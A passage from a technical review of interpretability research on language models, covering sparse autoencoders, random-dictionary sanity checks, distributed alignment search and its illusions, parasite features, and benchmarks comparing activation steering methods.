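The penalty harms rare features most because it applies at every training step, while their reconstruction errors rarely contribute to the loss. *C²R* (2026) similarly argues that the uniform penalty in OrtSAE, an orthogonality-based design from 2025, can destroy low-frequency features too early. C²R's own penalty depends on both how strongly the latents fire and how much their decoder vectors overlap.

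Training for reconstruction already discourages some overlap between directions. Costa and Tolooshams show for tied SAEs that when two latents fire together, a training step can push their vectors towards orthogonality. An explicit penalty on overlap therefore matters most for pairs that seldom fire together, whose overlap causes the least trouble. If the network uses the overlapping directions p and (p + c)/√2 for two features that never occur together, the penalty wrongly favours p and c.

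*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead penalises the dot product of one latent's encoder vector with another's decoder vector. This discourages leakage but allows decoder vectors to overlap, and the paper reports that it greatly reduces dead latents. The penalty would not prevent absorption, because these dot products are already zero when absorption occurs. The parent's encoder vector, p − c, is orthogonal to the child's decoder vector, (p + c)/√2, and the child's encoder vector, √2 c, is orthogonal to the parent's decoder vector, p.

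Low average overlap is also poor evidence that a dictionary has learned anything. For 73,728 vectors in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the root-mean-square cosine between pairs cannot be lower than 0.0205, and random vectors already reach 0.0208.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well SAEs score when part of the pair stays random. The same researchers had earlier designed OrtSAE. They used three baselines:

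- The frozen decoder keeps its random decoder vectors throughout, and only the encoder and biases train.
- The soft-frozen decoder trains, but each decoder vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random encoder vectors, while the thresholds and decoder train.

The SAEs have 73,728 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. The table gives explained variance for JumpReLU SAEs and a causal editing score for BatchTopK SAEs, mostly at an L0 of 160. For example, the editing test copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

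| SAE | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. When a classifier could use only one latent, the SAE with a frozen decoder matched the fully trained SAE, with both scoring 0.70 at an L0 of 225, and the SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests do not show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

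The near-ties with the soft-frozen decoder are weaker evidence than they look. A decoder vector that starts out orthogonal to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its own starting direction. Two random vectors in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder can learn a great deal. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test of random directions, and it did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

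Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn when each latent fires. Interpretability and probing scores depend on firing, so they can be high even if the decoder vectors mean nothing. Freezing the encoder is a harder test for those measures, and only about 30% of latents then scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The probing score of 0.65 is harder to dismiss, but the probing test uses the best of tens of thousands of latents, and some random directions will separate two groups of texts by chance. The editing test also involves training a mask to select which latents to copy, so it can succeed by combining many latents that mean little individually.

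Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen baseline because they noticed that SAE training loss levels off early, while the decoder vectors are still near their starting directions. This might help explain why dictionaries trained from different seeds differ, since each would keep part of its own random start. It also fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that longer training increases the overlap between them.

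A synthetic test avoids unreliable scores because the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8, although its explained variance was about 0.67.

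When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance. The SAEs found almost only the most common features. The features occurred independently, so neither absorption nor hedging can explain the failure.

### Training without a decoder

The most extreme limit on the dictionary is to have none. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, trains only an encoder, whose outputs are uⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). He treats each output as the distance from the input to a learned prototype, so a low value means a good match. Three terms replace reconstruction and the sparsity penalty:

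loss = −log Σⱼ exp(−uⱼ) − λ₁ Σⱼ log Var(uⱼ) + λ₂ ‖Corr(u) − I‖²

The first term is low if at least one prototype is close to the input. Its gradient with respect to each output uⱼ is exp(−uⱼ) divided by the total Σ exp(−uⱼ). If three prototypes are at distances 1, 3 and 4, their shares are 84%, 11% and 4%, so the input changes the closest prototype most. The variance term stops outputs from becoming constant, and the correlation term stops them from duplicating one another.

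Oursland tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with 64 outputs. With the first term alone, all 64 died, because that term is minimised when every distance is zero. Adding the variance term kept all of them alive but left many similar, with squared correlations that summed to 1,875 out of a possible 4,032. Adding the correlation term reduced the sum to 29. Without the first term, the other two still prevented dead outputs, and the sum was 28.

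Constraints on variance and correlation alone cannot determine a linear encoder's directions. If its outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any rotation of them will also be uncorrelated and have equal variance.

A simple classifier trained on the outputs identified 93.4% of digits, compared with 90.3% for a small, untuned SAE and about 92% for the raw pixels. The encoder vectors looked like whole digits, while the SAE's looked mostly like noise. Using the encoder's transpose as a substitute decoder gave a reconstruction error of 0.143, compared with 0.026 for the SAE.

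Oursland reports that 27% of the outputs are nonzero on an average input, compared with 50% for the SAE, and counts this as greater sparsity. But he defines zero as a strong match, so an average input strongly matches about 47 of the 64 prototypes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each prototype specialises in a small part of the data.

The images have 784 pixels, so an experiment with 64 outputs does not test whether the method can separate more features than dimensions. Oursland has not tried the method on language models. To work there, it would also need another way to find the direction each feature writes, because without a decoder there is no vector to add to an activation.

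## Invertible maps for testing a chosen concept

An invertible map needs no separately trained decoder, because its inverse turns the new coordinates back into the original activation. Every such map reconstructs perfectly, so researchers cannot use reconstruction error to choose between sets of directions. The directions come instead from a hypothesis about how the network works, which they state in advance and test by editing activations.

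### Distributed alignment search

The hypothesis is that a network uses a small algorithm with an intermediate variable. For example, one algorithm for two-digit addition adds the ones digits, checks whether their sum exceeds 9, and if so carries one to the tens. The intermediate variable is the carry, which is 1 in 27 + 64 = 91 and 0 in 18 + 11 = 29. Running the algorithm on 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11 gives 81. If a network uses this algorithm, it should also answer 81 when the part of its activation that holds the carry for 27 + 64 is replaced with the same part from 18 + 11.

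This edit is an interchange intervention. The input that supplies the copied value is the source, and the input that receives it is the base. Copying single neurons works only if a few neurons hold the variable and nothing else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, therefore proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the coordinates in which to make the swap:

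1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates to swap.
2. Map the base and source activations to the new coordinates, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, and apply the inverse map.
3. Run the rest of the network on the result, and compare its output with the algorithm's output after the same replacement.
4. Adjust the map by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, keeping the network's own weights fixed.

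The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test pairs on which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the hand-chosen number of coordinates with a learned mask, which sets how much of the source's value to copy for each coordinate.

A perfect score can be uninformative. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and then swapped 256 coordinates at each layer. Up to layer 4 they could locate each number separately, which suggests that the network had not yet added them. Yet the hypothesis that the network already held the total scored perfectly at every layer. Swapping everything that affects the answer always produces the source input's answer, and 256 coordinates were evidently enough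 to do that.

The variable may also be a combination of simpler ones. Geiger and colleagues found a perfect alignment for a variable recording whether one word entails another, but the aligned representation decomposed into representations of the two words. The representation of whether two objects are equal did not decompose this way. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several different algorithms can align with the same network.

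### The swap as an encoder-decoder pair

If the map is linear, with matrix Φ, each coordinate has an encoder vector r (a row of Φ) and a decoder vector w (the matching column of Φ⁻¹). Swapping that coordinate changes the base activation x_b to

x_b + (r·(x_s − x_b)) w

where x_s is the source activation. The encoder vector measures how much the two inputs differ, and the edit adds that multiple of the decoder vector.

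Because ΦΦ⁻¹ is the identity, each encoder vector has a dot product of 1 with its own decoder vector (an alignment score of 1) and 0 with all the others. If Φ is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose, so r and w are equal, as in a tied SAE. In a general invertible linear map they can differ greatly, since any two vectors with r·w = 1 can belong to the same coordinate of some invertible map.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (g, n). The first encodes the gender of a sentence's subject and has no effect on the output. The second controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The value of g is −1 for "The man" and 1 for "The woman", while n is the same for both. Someone tests the false hypothesis that gender determines the number of the verb by copying a coordinate from "The woman" into "The man".

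With a rotation, the encoder and decoder vectors are both (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the angle from the g axis. The swap changes n by 2 cos θ sin θ, which reaches its maximum of 1 at 45 degrees. As θ increases, the decoder writes more along n, but the encoder reads less of g.

A general linear map can use the encoder vector (1, ε) and the decoder vector (0, 1/ε), whose dot product is 1 for any ε above zero. The swap then changes n by 2/ε, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

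| Map | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Change in (g, n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation at 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) |
| Linear, ε = 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Linear, ε = 0.1 | (1, 0.1) | (0, 10) | (0, 20) |

The linear map still reconstructs every activation exactly, even though its first coordinate responds to gender and writes verb number. Its second coordinate, with encoder vector (1, 0) and decoder vector (1, −1/ε), cancels the resulting error. The swap changes only the first coordinate, so the second no longer cancels the error, and the network receives a large change in n that gender never causes by itself.

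An SAE could contain a latent with the same two vectors, but if that latent writes the wrong direction, the reconstruction error increases unless other latents correct it, and few others are active in a sparse code. DAS with a linear map has no such penalty.

### The dispute over illusions

The rotation in this example resembles the counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024) from the discussion of misleading interventions. The main difference is that their n is normally inactive. They call the result an interpretability illusion and consider it unfaithful because it relies on g, which has no effect on the output.

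Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), their answer was that a network's real representation of a concept may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an edit that uses such a direction is not necessarily unfaithful. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), Wu and colleagues also attributed some of the illusions to how they were evaluated, and argued that the verdict depends on how causation is defined. Geiger co-wrote both the original paper and the reply.

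In the gender example, if ordinary activations are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), the network changes g and n together, so g is part of the feature even though nothing downstream uses it. The 45-degree swap turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), which is exactly the source's activation. If ordinary activations are instead (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the same swap turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), which no ordinary input produces. This second edit creates an effect rather than using a real feature, as the first does. Wu and colleagues therefore seem right that including an ignored direction does not by itself make an edit invalid, but their point does not justify the second edit.

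It would help to check whether swapped activations resemble ordinary ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies edits that fail this check. According to *Parasite Features*, the paper distinguishes harmless departures, which only involve directions the network ignores, from pernicious ones, which push the network into unfamiliar states.

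### Parasite features

A false feature can pass even this check. Suppose n is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "The woman" is (1, −1). Swapping with the encoder vector (1, 1) and the decoder vector (0, 1) turns the activation for "The man" into (−1, 1), the ordinary activation for "The men". The network then predicts "are", which is correct for that activation, but gender does not affect verbs when the network runs normally.

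Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. Their definition has two parts:

- A discriminative direction separates the inputs. The activation's dot product with it is above a positive threshold if the input has some property, and below the negative of that threshold if not.
- A steering direction controls the output. The network gives one kind of answer when the dot product is above a second threshold, and the other kind when it is below the negative of that threshold.

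A parasite feature uses the first direction to move activations along the second, although the two are causally independent in the network. Makelov and colleagues' illusions are a special case in which the discriminative direction has no effect on later layers. In general, that direction may represent a real feature that the network uses for something else.

The weakness is that the paper defines "causally independent" only informally. It suggests looking for directions that concern unrelated properties, such as gender and verb number, or that do not interact in the computation. Whether a coordinate counts as a parasite therefore depends partly on the researcher's judgement.

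### When a parasite is possible

*Parasite Features* proves that a linear map can find a parasite feature if the inputs separate cleanly enough. The encoder vector is the discriminative direction. If the two directions are orthogonal, the decoder vector is the discriminative direction plus λ times the steering direction. The number λ has to be large enough for a swap between the two groups to change the output, and small enough for a swap within one group to leave it alone:

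(n_max + t) / D < λ < gap / spread

Here n_max is the largest |n| on any input, and t is the steering threshold. D is twice the discriminative threshold, so the groups are at least D apart along g. The gap is the smallest distance between an input's |n| and t, and the spread is the largest difference in g within one group.

For example, let g lie between 1 and 1.2 for feminine subjects and between −1.2 and −1 for masculine ones. Let n lie between −3 and −2, with a steering threshold of 1. Then λ must lie between (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and 1/0.2 = 5. At λ = 3, a swap from a feminine to a masculine subject raises n by at least 6, which takes even n = −3 past the threshold. A swap between two subjects of the same gender changes n by at most 0.6, which is too little to matter.

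A second theorem covers rotations, with the swapped coordinate halfway between the two directions. (The published proof subtracts the steering direction instead of adding it, but the argument works with the sign corrected.) A rotation cannot amplify the difference between the groups, so the discriminative threshold itself has to exceed n_max + t. In the example, the genders would have to be more than 8 apart along g, whereas a separation of 2 is enough for the linear map. The theorem also limits how much g and n may vary within each group.

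Both proofs require the unedited network to already give the algorithm's answers, an assumption the theorems do not list. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing with any invertible map. A network that writes "is" after "The woman" will still do so after that swap, although the gender hypothesis requires "are". No invertible map can therefore make this network match the hypothesis on every pair. The assumption holds for a network that adds correctly, so the problem does not affect the addition experiment.

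### The agreement and addition experiments

Sutter and colleagues tested two kinds of map. The first is an ordinary rotation with a single swapped coordinate. The second rotates the activation, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates and swaps the first. When only one coordinate changes, the second kind can do anything a general linear map can, although they describe it as only slightly more expressive than a rotation. This is because the swap depends only on r and w, and the rotation can select a plane that contains both vectors. The results are therefore a test of linear maps in general.

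The agreement experiment used Pythia-1B and the false hypothesis that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. Every subject was singular, as in "The woman next to the counter". Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 others. They scored each swap by the logarithm of the factor by which it raised the odds of the target verb form against the original one. Linear maps had strong effects in many layers, and rotations had weaker ones.

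They repeated the experiment on two other networks. The table shows the best layer for each kind of map.

| Network | Rotation | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 (13 times) | 2.46 (12 times) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 (8 times) | 2.83 (17 times) |

For comparison, the best score for a real feature was 4.3, for number agreement in Pythia-1B, which means the odds shifted by a factor of about 74. The false feature has a weaker but still substantial effect. Because these scores measure a shift in the odds, the plural verb may still be less likely than the singular one after the swap.

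The GPT-2 result gives reason for caution about rotations, since they shifted verb number by gender about as well as the looser maps did. Every rotation is also a linear map, yet at layer 13 the rotation scored 2.13 and the linear map 0.92. Either training missed a better linear map or the map it found did not generalise. Differences between the two classes therefore reflect the difficulty of training as well as expressiveness.

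Unlike the hypothesis that gender controls verb number, the hypothesis that a network uses the carry in addition is plausible. It comes from a 2025 benchmark in which attempts to align the carry using rotations failed. The network, Llama-3.1-8B, answers over 99% of two-digit sums correctly. Sutter and colleagues trained linear maps on 34,400 pairs of sums and found one at layer 20 through which changing the carry changed the answer by 10, as the hypothesis predicts.

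They then used the same distinction between sums with and without a carry to train maps that change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, which no carry should do. All of these maps succeeded on at least 96.6% of test pairs. If a linear map can make a carry change the answer by 7, its success with 10 is weak evidence of how the network adds. This is the strongest result in the paper because it doesn't depend on judging which directions are independent.

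The geometry supports the same conclusion. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the plane of the two learned coordinates and recorded how the output changed. In the addition task, sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. The false agreement task gave the same pattern, but in genuine number agreement, each prompt already lay in the region that produces the matching verb form.

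They also deleted the plane found for the carry. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points. The network evidently depends little on this plane. They note that networks can compensate for deletions, so this evidence is weaker than the result with other amounts. Llama may still represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps nonlinearly.

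### Nonlinear maps fit any algorithm

A linear swap always adds a multiple of the same vector. A nonlinear invertible map can make a different change for every pair of inputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
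- At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Suppose the hypothesised variable is 0 for one input and 1 for another, and the map encodes them as (0, a) and (1, b), where a and b identify the inputs. Copying the variable from the second to the first produces (1, a), which is not the code of any ordinary activation. The inverse map can therefore send it to any unused activation, including one that makes the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. Repeating this for every pair turns the map into a lookup table, which produces a perfect score whatever the network computes.

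The assumptions are fairly mild for language models, though the third can fail if the final layer cannot produce every output. A larger limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that such a map exists. Gradient descent may not find it from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tested this on two tasks. They compared rotations, which they call linear maps, with reversible neural networks, which served as the nonlinear maps.

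The first task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal: (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The network has three layers of 16 neurons and solves the task almost perfectly. With rotations, accuracy for the variables x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network had finished using them. With a ten-layer reversible network, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were located. The nonlinear maps also scored above 80% on a network with random weights.

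One hypothesis, the algorithm that stores x₁ itself, scored near 50% with every map, which is chance level for a yes-or-no answer. The researchers think their reversible network was too small to fit it, so in practice a nonlinear map does not fit every algorithm.

The second task is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothesised variable is whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the Pythia models tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters learn the task. Nonlinear maps nonetheless aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The alignment was worse for the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, possibly because training made those models' activations too similar to one another.

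An untrained network does not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover these cases. But a swap between two different inputs lets the map do the computation that the network lacks.

For the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored close to perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The scores for rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, but the researchers say they cannot formally justify that intuition. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even they can contribute to the result.

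### Possible checks

Testing on new inputs reveals when a map has memorised its training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names in the second task and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. An ordinary split into training and test sentences had not revealed the memorisation, because the same names appeared in both.

Parasite features can survive such a test. *Parasite Features* reports a further experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B classified the sentiment of sentences of the form "The X was Y and Z". The noun X was about either food or entertainment, and the adjectives determined the right answer. A linear map learned to change the model's answer by swapping the type of noun. On nouns and adjectives that were not in its training data, a swap made the target answer 37 times as likely relative to the other. The map had learned a general property of the activations'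 geometry, but not one the network uses to classify sentiment.

Limiting the map to rotations reduces the risk but does not remove it, as the results from GPT-2 Medium show. A rotation will also miss any feature that the network encodes nonlinearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends linear maps when there is reason to believe the feature is linear, and otherwise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Researchers who train classifiers on activations have faced the same problem for years. They have proposed measuring how well a classifier can memorise arbitrary labels, or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, but have not agreed on a solution.

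A more direct control is to run the same search, with the same maps and data, on deliberately false hypotheses, such as that a carry changes the answer by 7. A high score for the real hypothesis is evidence for it only if the false ones score much lower. This control requires little more than repeating the training, which took 95 minutes per layer on one GPU for the addition task. A trivial hypothesis could still pass, as the total did in Pîslar and colleagues' experiment, so the researcher also has to check that the variable is not just another name for the answer.

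## Detection, steering and replacement of activations

An interchange intervention uses a coordinate's encoder vector to read and its decoder vector to write, but many uses of an SAE need only one of the two. To detect a feature, a researcher needs only the latent's encoder vector, bias and threshold. To steer the network towards a feature, a researcher can add a multiple of the decoder vector to the activation without running the encoder. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction requires the whole SAE, so reconstruction error matters most for this use.

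Clamping, another way to steer, sets a latent's value to a chosen number α. If the researcher keeps the reconstruction error, clamping adds (α − z)d to the activation, where z is the latent's original value and d is its decoder vector. The encoder computes z, so it affects the size of the edit but not its direction. For example, if α = 5 and z = 2, the activation changes by 3d.

### Filters and patterns

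Researchers who study brain recordings have long had to distinguish the direction used to read out a source (a filter) from the direction in which the source shows up in the recording (its pattern). An electrode picks up many sources at once, so a good filter gives weight to some electrodes only because they help to cancel noise. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* warns that this makes filters hard to interpret, and recommends looking at patterns.

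Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) showed how to get from one to the other in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. For a single filter w, their formula, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* restates, is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Here a is the pattern, Σ is the covariance matrix of the recordings (or activations), and wᵀΣw is the variance of the reading w·x. The formula works because Σw is the covariance between the activation and the reading. If the reading tracks one feature and the rest of the activation is uncorrelated with that feature, Σw points along the feature's direction. Conversely, the best linear reading direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹a, which generally differs from a unless a is a principal axis of the data.

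Suppose the strengths of the two directions introduced at the start, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), vary independently with variance 1. The covariance matrix Σ then has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The encoder vector w = (1, −0.75) gives Σw = (1, 0) and wᵀΣw = 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which is d₁. Steering with the encoder vector instead would be a mistake, because w equals 1.56d₁ − 0.94d₂. Adding it strengthens the first feature but also suppresses the second by 60% as much.

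Noise brings the two directions closer together. If the activations also contain independent noise of variance 1 in every direction, the best reading direction is proportional to (1, −0.29). The same effect favoured tied weights in noisy data.

The pattern can also be wrong when the two strengths are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives d₁ + 0.5d₂ = (1.3, 0.4), which mixes in the correlated feature much as hedging does. Applying the matrix version of the formula to both filters at once separates the two features again.

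Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use this result to argue that an SAE's decoder vectors, not its encoder vectors, represent its features. They do not mention that, for fixed codes and an unconstrained decoder, the dictionary with the lowest squared error is Cov(x, z) Cov(z)⁻¹. This is the matrix version of Haufe's formula, with the SAE's codes in place of linear readings. Training on squared error therefore pushes the decoder towards the patterns of whatever the encoder reads, whether or not those are true features.

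### Projecting the vectors onto the vocabulary

In the earlier comparison with a language model's vocabulary, the dot product of an encoder vector with a token's input embedding estimates how strongly that token activates the latent. The dot product of a decoder vector with a token's output direction estimates how much the latent raises the token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. By this estimate, one latent at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B raises the logits of "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

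Liu and Deng count a latent as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on few tokens. They set each cutoff at the median for one reference layer and apply it to all layers. The table gives the average share of latents that pass all three tests.

| Network | Decoder vectors that pass | Encoder vectors that pass |
|---|---|---|
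| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 8.9% |

In Llama, the decoder's pass rate rises with depth while the encoder's falls, and the two cross at layer 11, where both are below 1%. The share of latents that pass on both sides can't exceed the lower of the two rates, so it is probably under 1% in every layer. Nearly all the passing latents therefore pass on only one side. On average, about 6,800 of the 32,768 latents per layer pass only on the decoder side and 2,900 only on the encoder side. For Gemma, the average pass rates don't determine the overlap, but it may be large because encoder and decoder vectors are usually close in those SAEs.

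The percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. For decoder vectors in Gemma-2-9B, the percentage falls from 50.5% with the loosest cutoffs tested to 10.0% with the strictest. The trends across layers are more stable.

Liu and Deng also deleted semantic latents and measured the change in the logit of each latent's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for non-semantic latents active at the same position. I think this exaggerates the contrast, because they matched the latents by decoder length but not by activation, and tested each semantic latent where it was most active. Deletion also doesn't test the encoder projection, as they point out, because it removes what the latent writes, not what it reads.

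A decoder vector with no coherent list of tokens may still affect the network's computation. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder vectors by the matrices that determine which positions the next layer's attention heads attend to. In a simulated competition among all latents, 54% of those in Gemma-2-9B and 10% of those in Llama directed over 95% of their attention to ten others in at least one head. Deleting such latents changed the real attention pattern far more than deleting the comparison latents, though these comparisons have the same weakness.

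### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering separately. For each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense.

For detection, the SAE method used the encoder vector of the latent whose label matched the concept. The score is AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so chance is 0.5. For steering, the method added the same latent's decoder vector while the network answered an instruction. A language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: the concept, the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any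 of them is low. The researchers chose the steering strength for each concept on half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent with the best detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
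| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe and the difference of means illustrate Haufe's result. The probe's vector is a filter, trained to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it. The difference of means is the average activation on the first group minus the average on the second. For a standard linear discriminant classifier, Haufe's formula turns the filter into the difference of means, up to scale. The match isn't exact for AxBench's probe, which was trained by logistic regression. The two methods detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well.

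The difference between detection and steering is even clearer in the two SAE rows. Choosing the latent that best detected the concept in 144 labelled training texts raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The original latents evidently scored low on detection largely because their labels were wrong or shallow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels often describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas. Detection was also an easy test, since counting words scored 0.914.

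ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one vector for each concept and uses it for both reading and writing, like a latent with tied weights. It trains the vector to make the network more likely to produce text that contains the concept. It steered over three times as well as the SAE, so good steering does not require separate vectors if labels are available. Training on the network's output is not enough to ensure good steering, since another method that trained a steering vector this way scored only 0.026.

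Steering without an SAE also did better in a more recent comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues report results from CLaS-Bench, which tests whether an edit can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A difference of means between activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for a difference of means between SAE codes. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

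### Input and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue that SAEs steer poorly when researchers choose the wrong latents. They give each latent two scores, both based on the tokens its decoder vector promotes most. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the latent. The output score measures how well they match the latent's effect on the text the network generates.

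For example, a latent might fire on "Paris" and have a decoder vector pointing towards "Paris", but hardly change the output when a researcher amplifies it. Such a latent would have a high input score and a low output score. Arad and colleagues find that latents with high output scores steer much better, while those with high input scores are relatively ineffective, even when they seem relevant to the concept. They tested only single latents from the residual stream of Gemma 2 models.

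*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) supports the distinction but proposes a better way to choose latents. It compares many trained SAEs and finds a rank correlation of only 0.298 between interpretability and steering performance. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair is therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time. The paper selects latents by how much amplifying them changes next-token probabilities. Across three language models, it reports 52.5% better steering with this method than with selection by output score. The weight penalty discussed earlier also raised measured steering success without changing interpretability scores much.

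Jørgensen and Hansen reach a different conclusion about selection. They labelled Gemma Scope latents using tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent matched a tag if the share of tokens on which it fired predicted the tag well. They discarded latents with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches on each site and clamped those latents in Gemma-2-9B. On several sites, steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, which fine-tunes the network through small added weight matrices. Steering still scored below prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so a latent's ability to detect a tag can evidently help predict whether it steers.

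In AxBench, by contrast, choosing latents by detection did not help. But AxBench fixed the concepts in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that some latent matched best. Their method therefore shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but not that it has one for every concept a user might want. Their LoRA score also comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting did better on the simpler Stack Exchange tags than on the original labels, and LoRA might have too.

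Good steering does not in any case prove that the network uses the feature, as parasite features show.

### Training on the network's output

Steering does not require accurate reconstructions, at least if the edit keeps the reconstruction error. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* (2024) reports that sparsity predicted the quality of edits better than recovered loss did. The task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi, which ends "Kristi gave it to". But a reconstruction that replaces the activation must preserve the information later layers use, and squared error measures that poorly.

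Suppose an activation (u, v) has variance 9 along u and 1 along v, and the output depends only on v. An SAE that minimises squared error and has room for only one direction keeps u, because dropping u would add an error of 9 and dropping v adds only 1. Its reconstruction explains 90% of the variance but loses all the information the output depends on. Keeping v would leave the output unchanged, although it would explain only 10% of the variance.

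End-to-end SAEs address this by including the network's output in the loss. One form is

loss = KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̂)) + β‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

where p(x) is the network's prediction from the original activation and p(x̂) its prediction from the reconstruction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second prediction is from the first. For a small error e = x̂ − x, it is approximately ½eᵀFe, where the matrix F (the Fisher information) measures how sensitive the prediction is to each direction. End-to-end training thus weights the squared error by its effect on the output, and the weights vary with the input.

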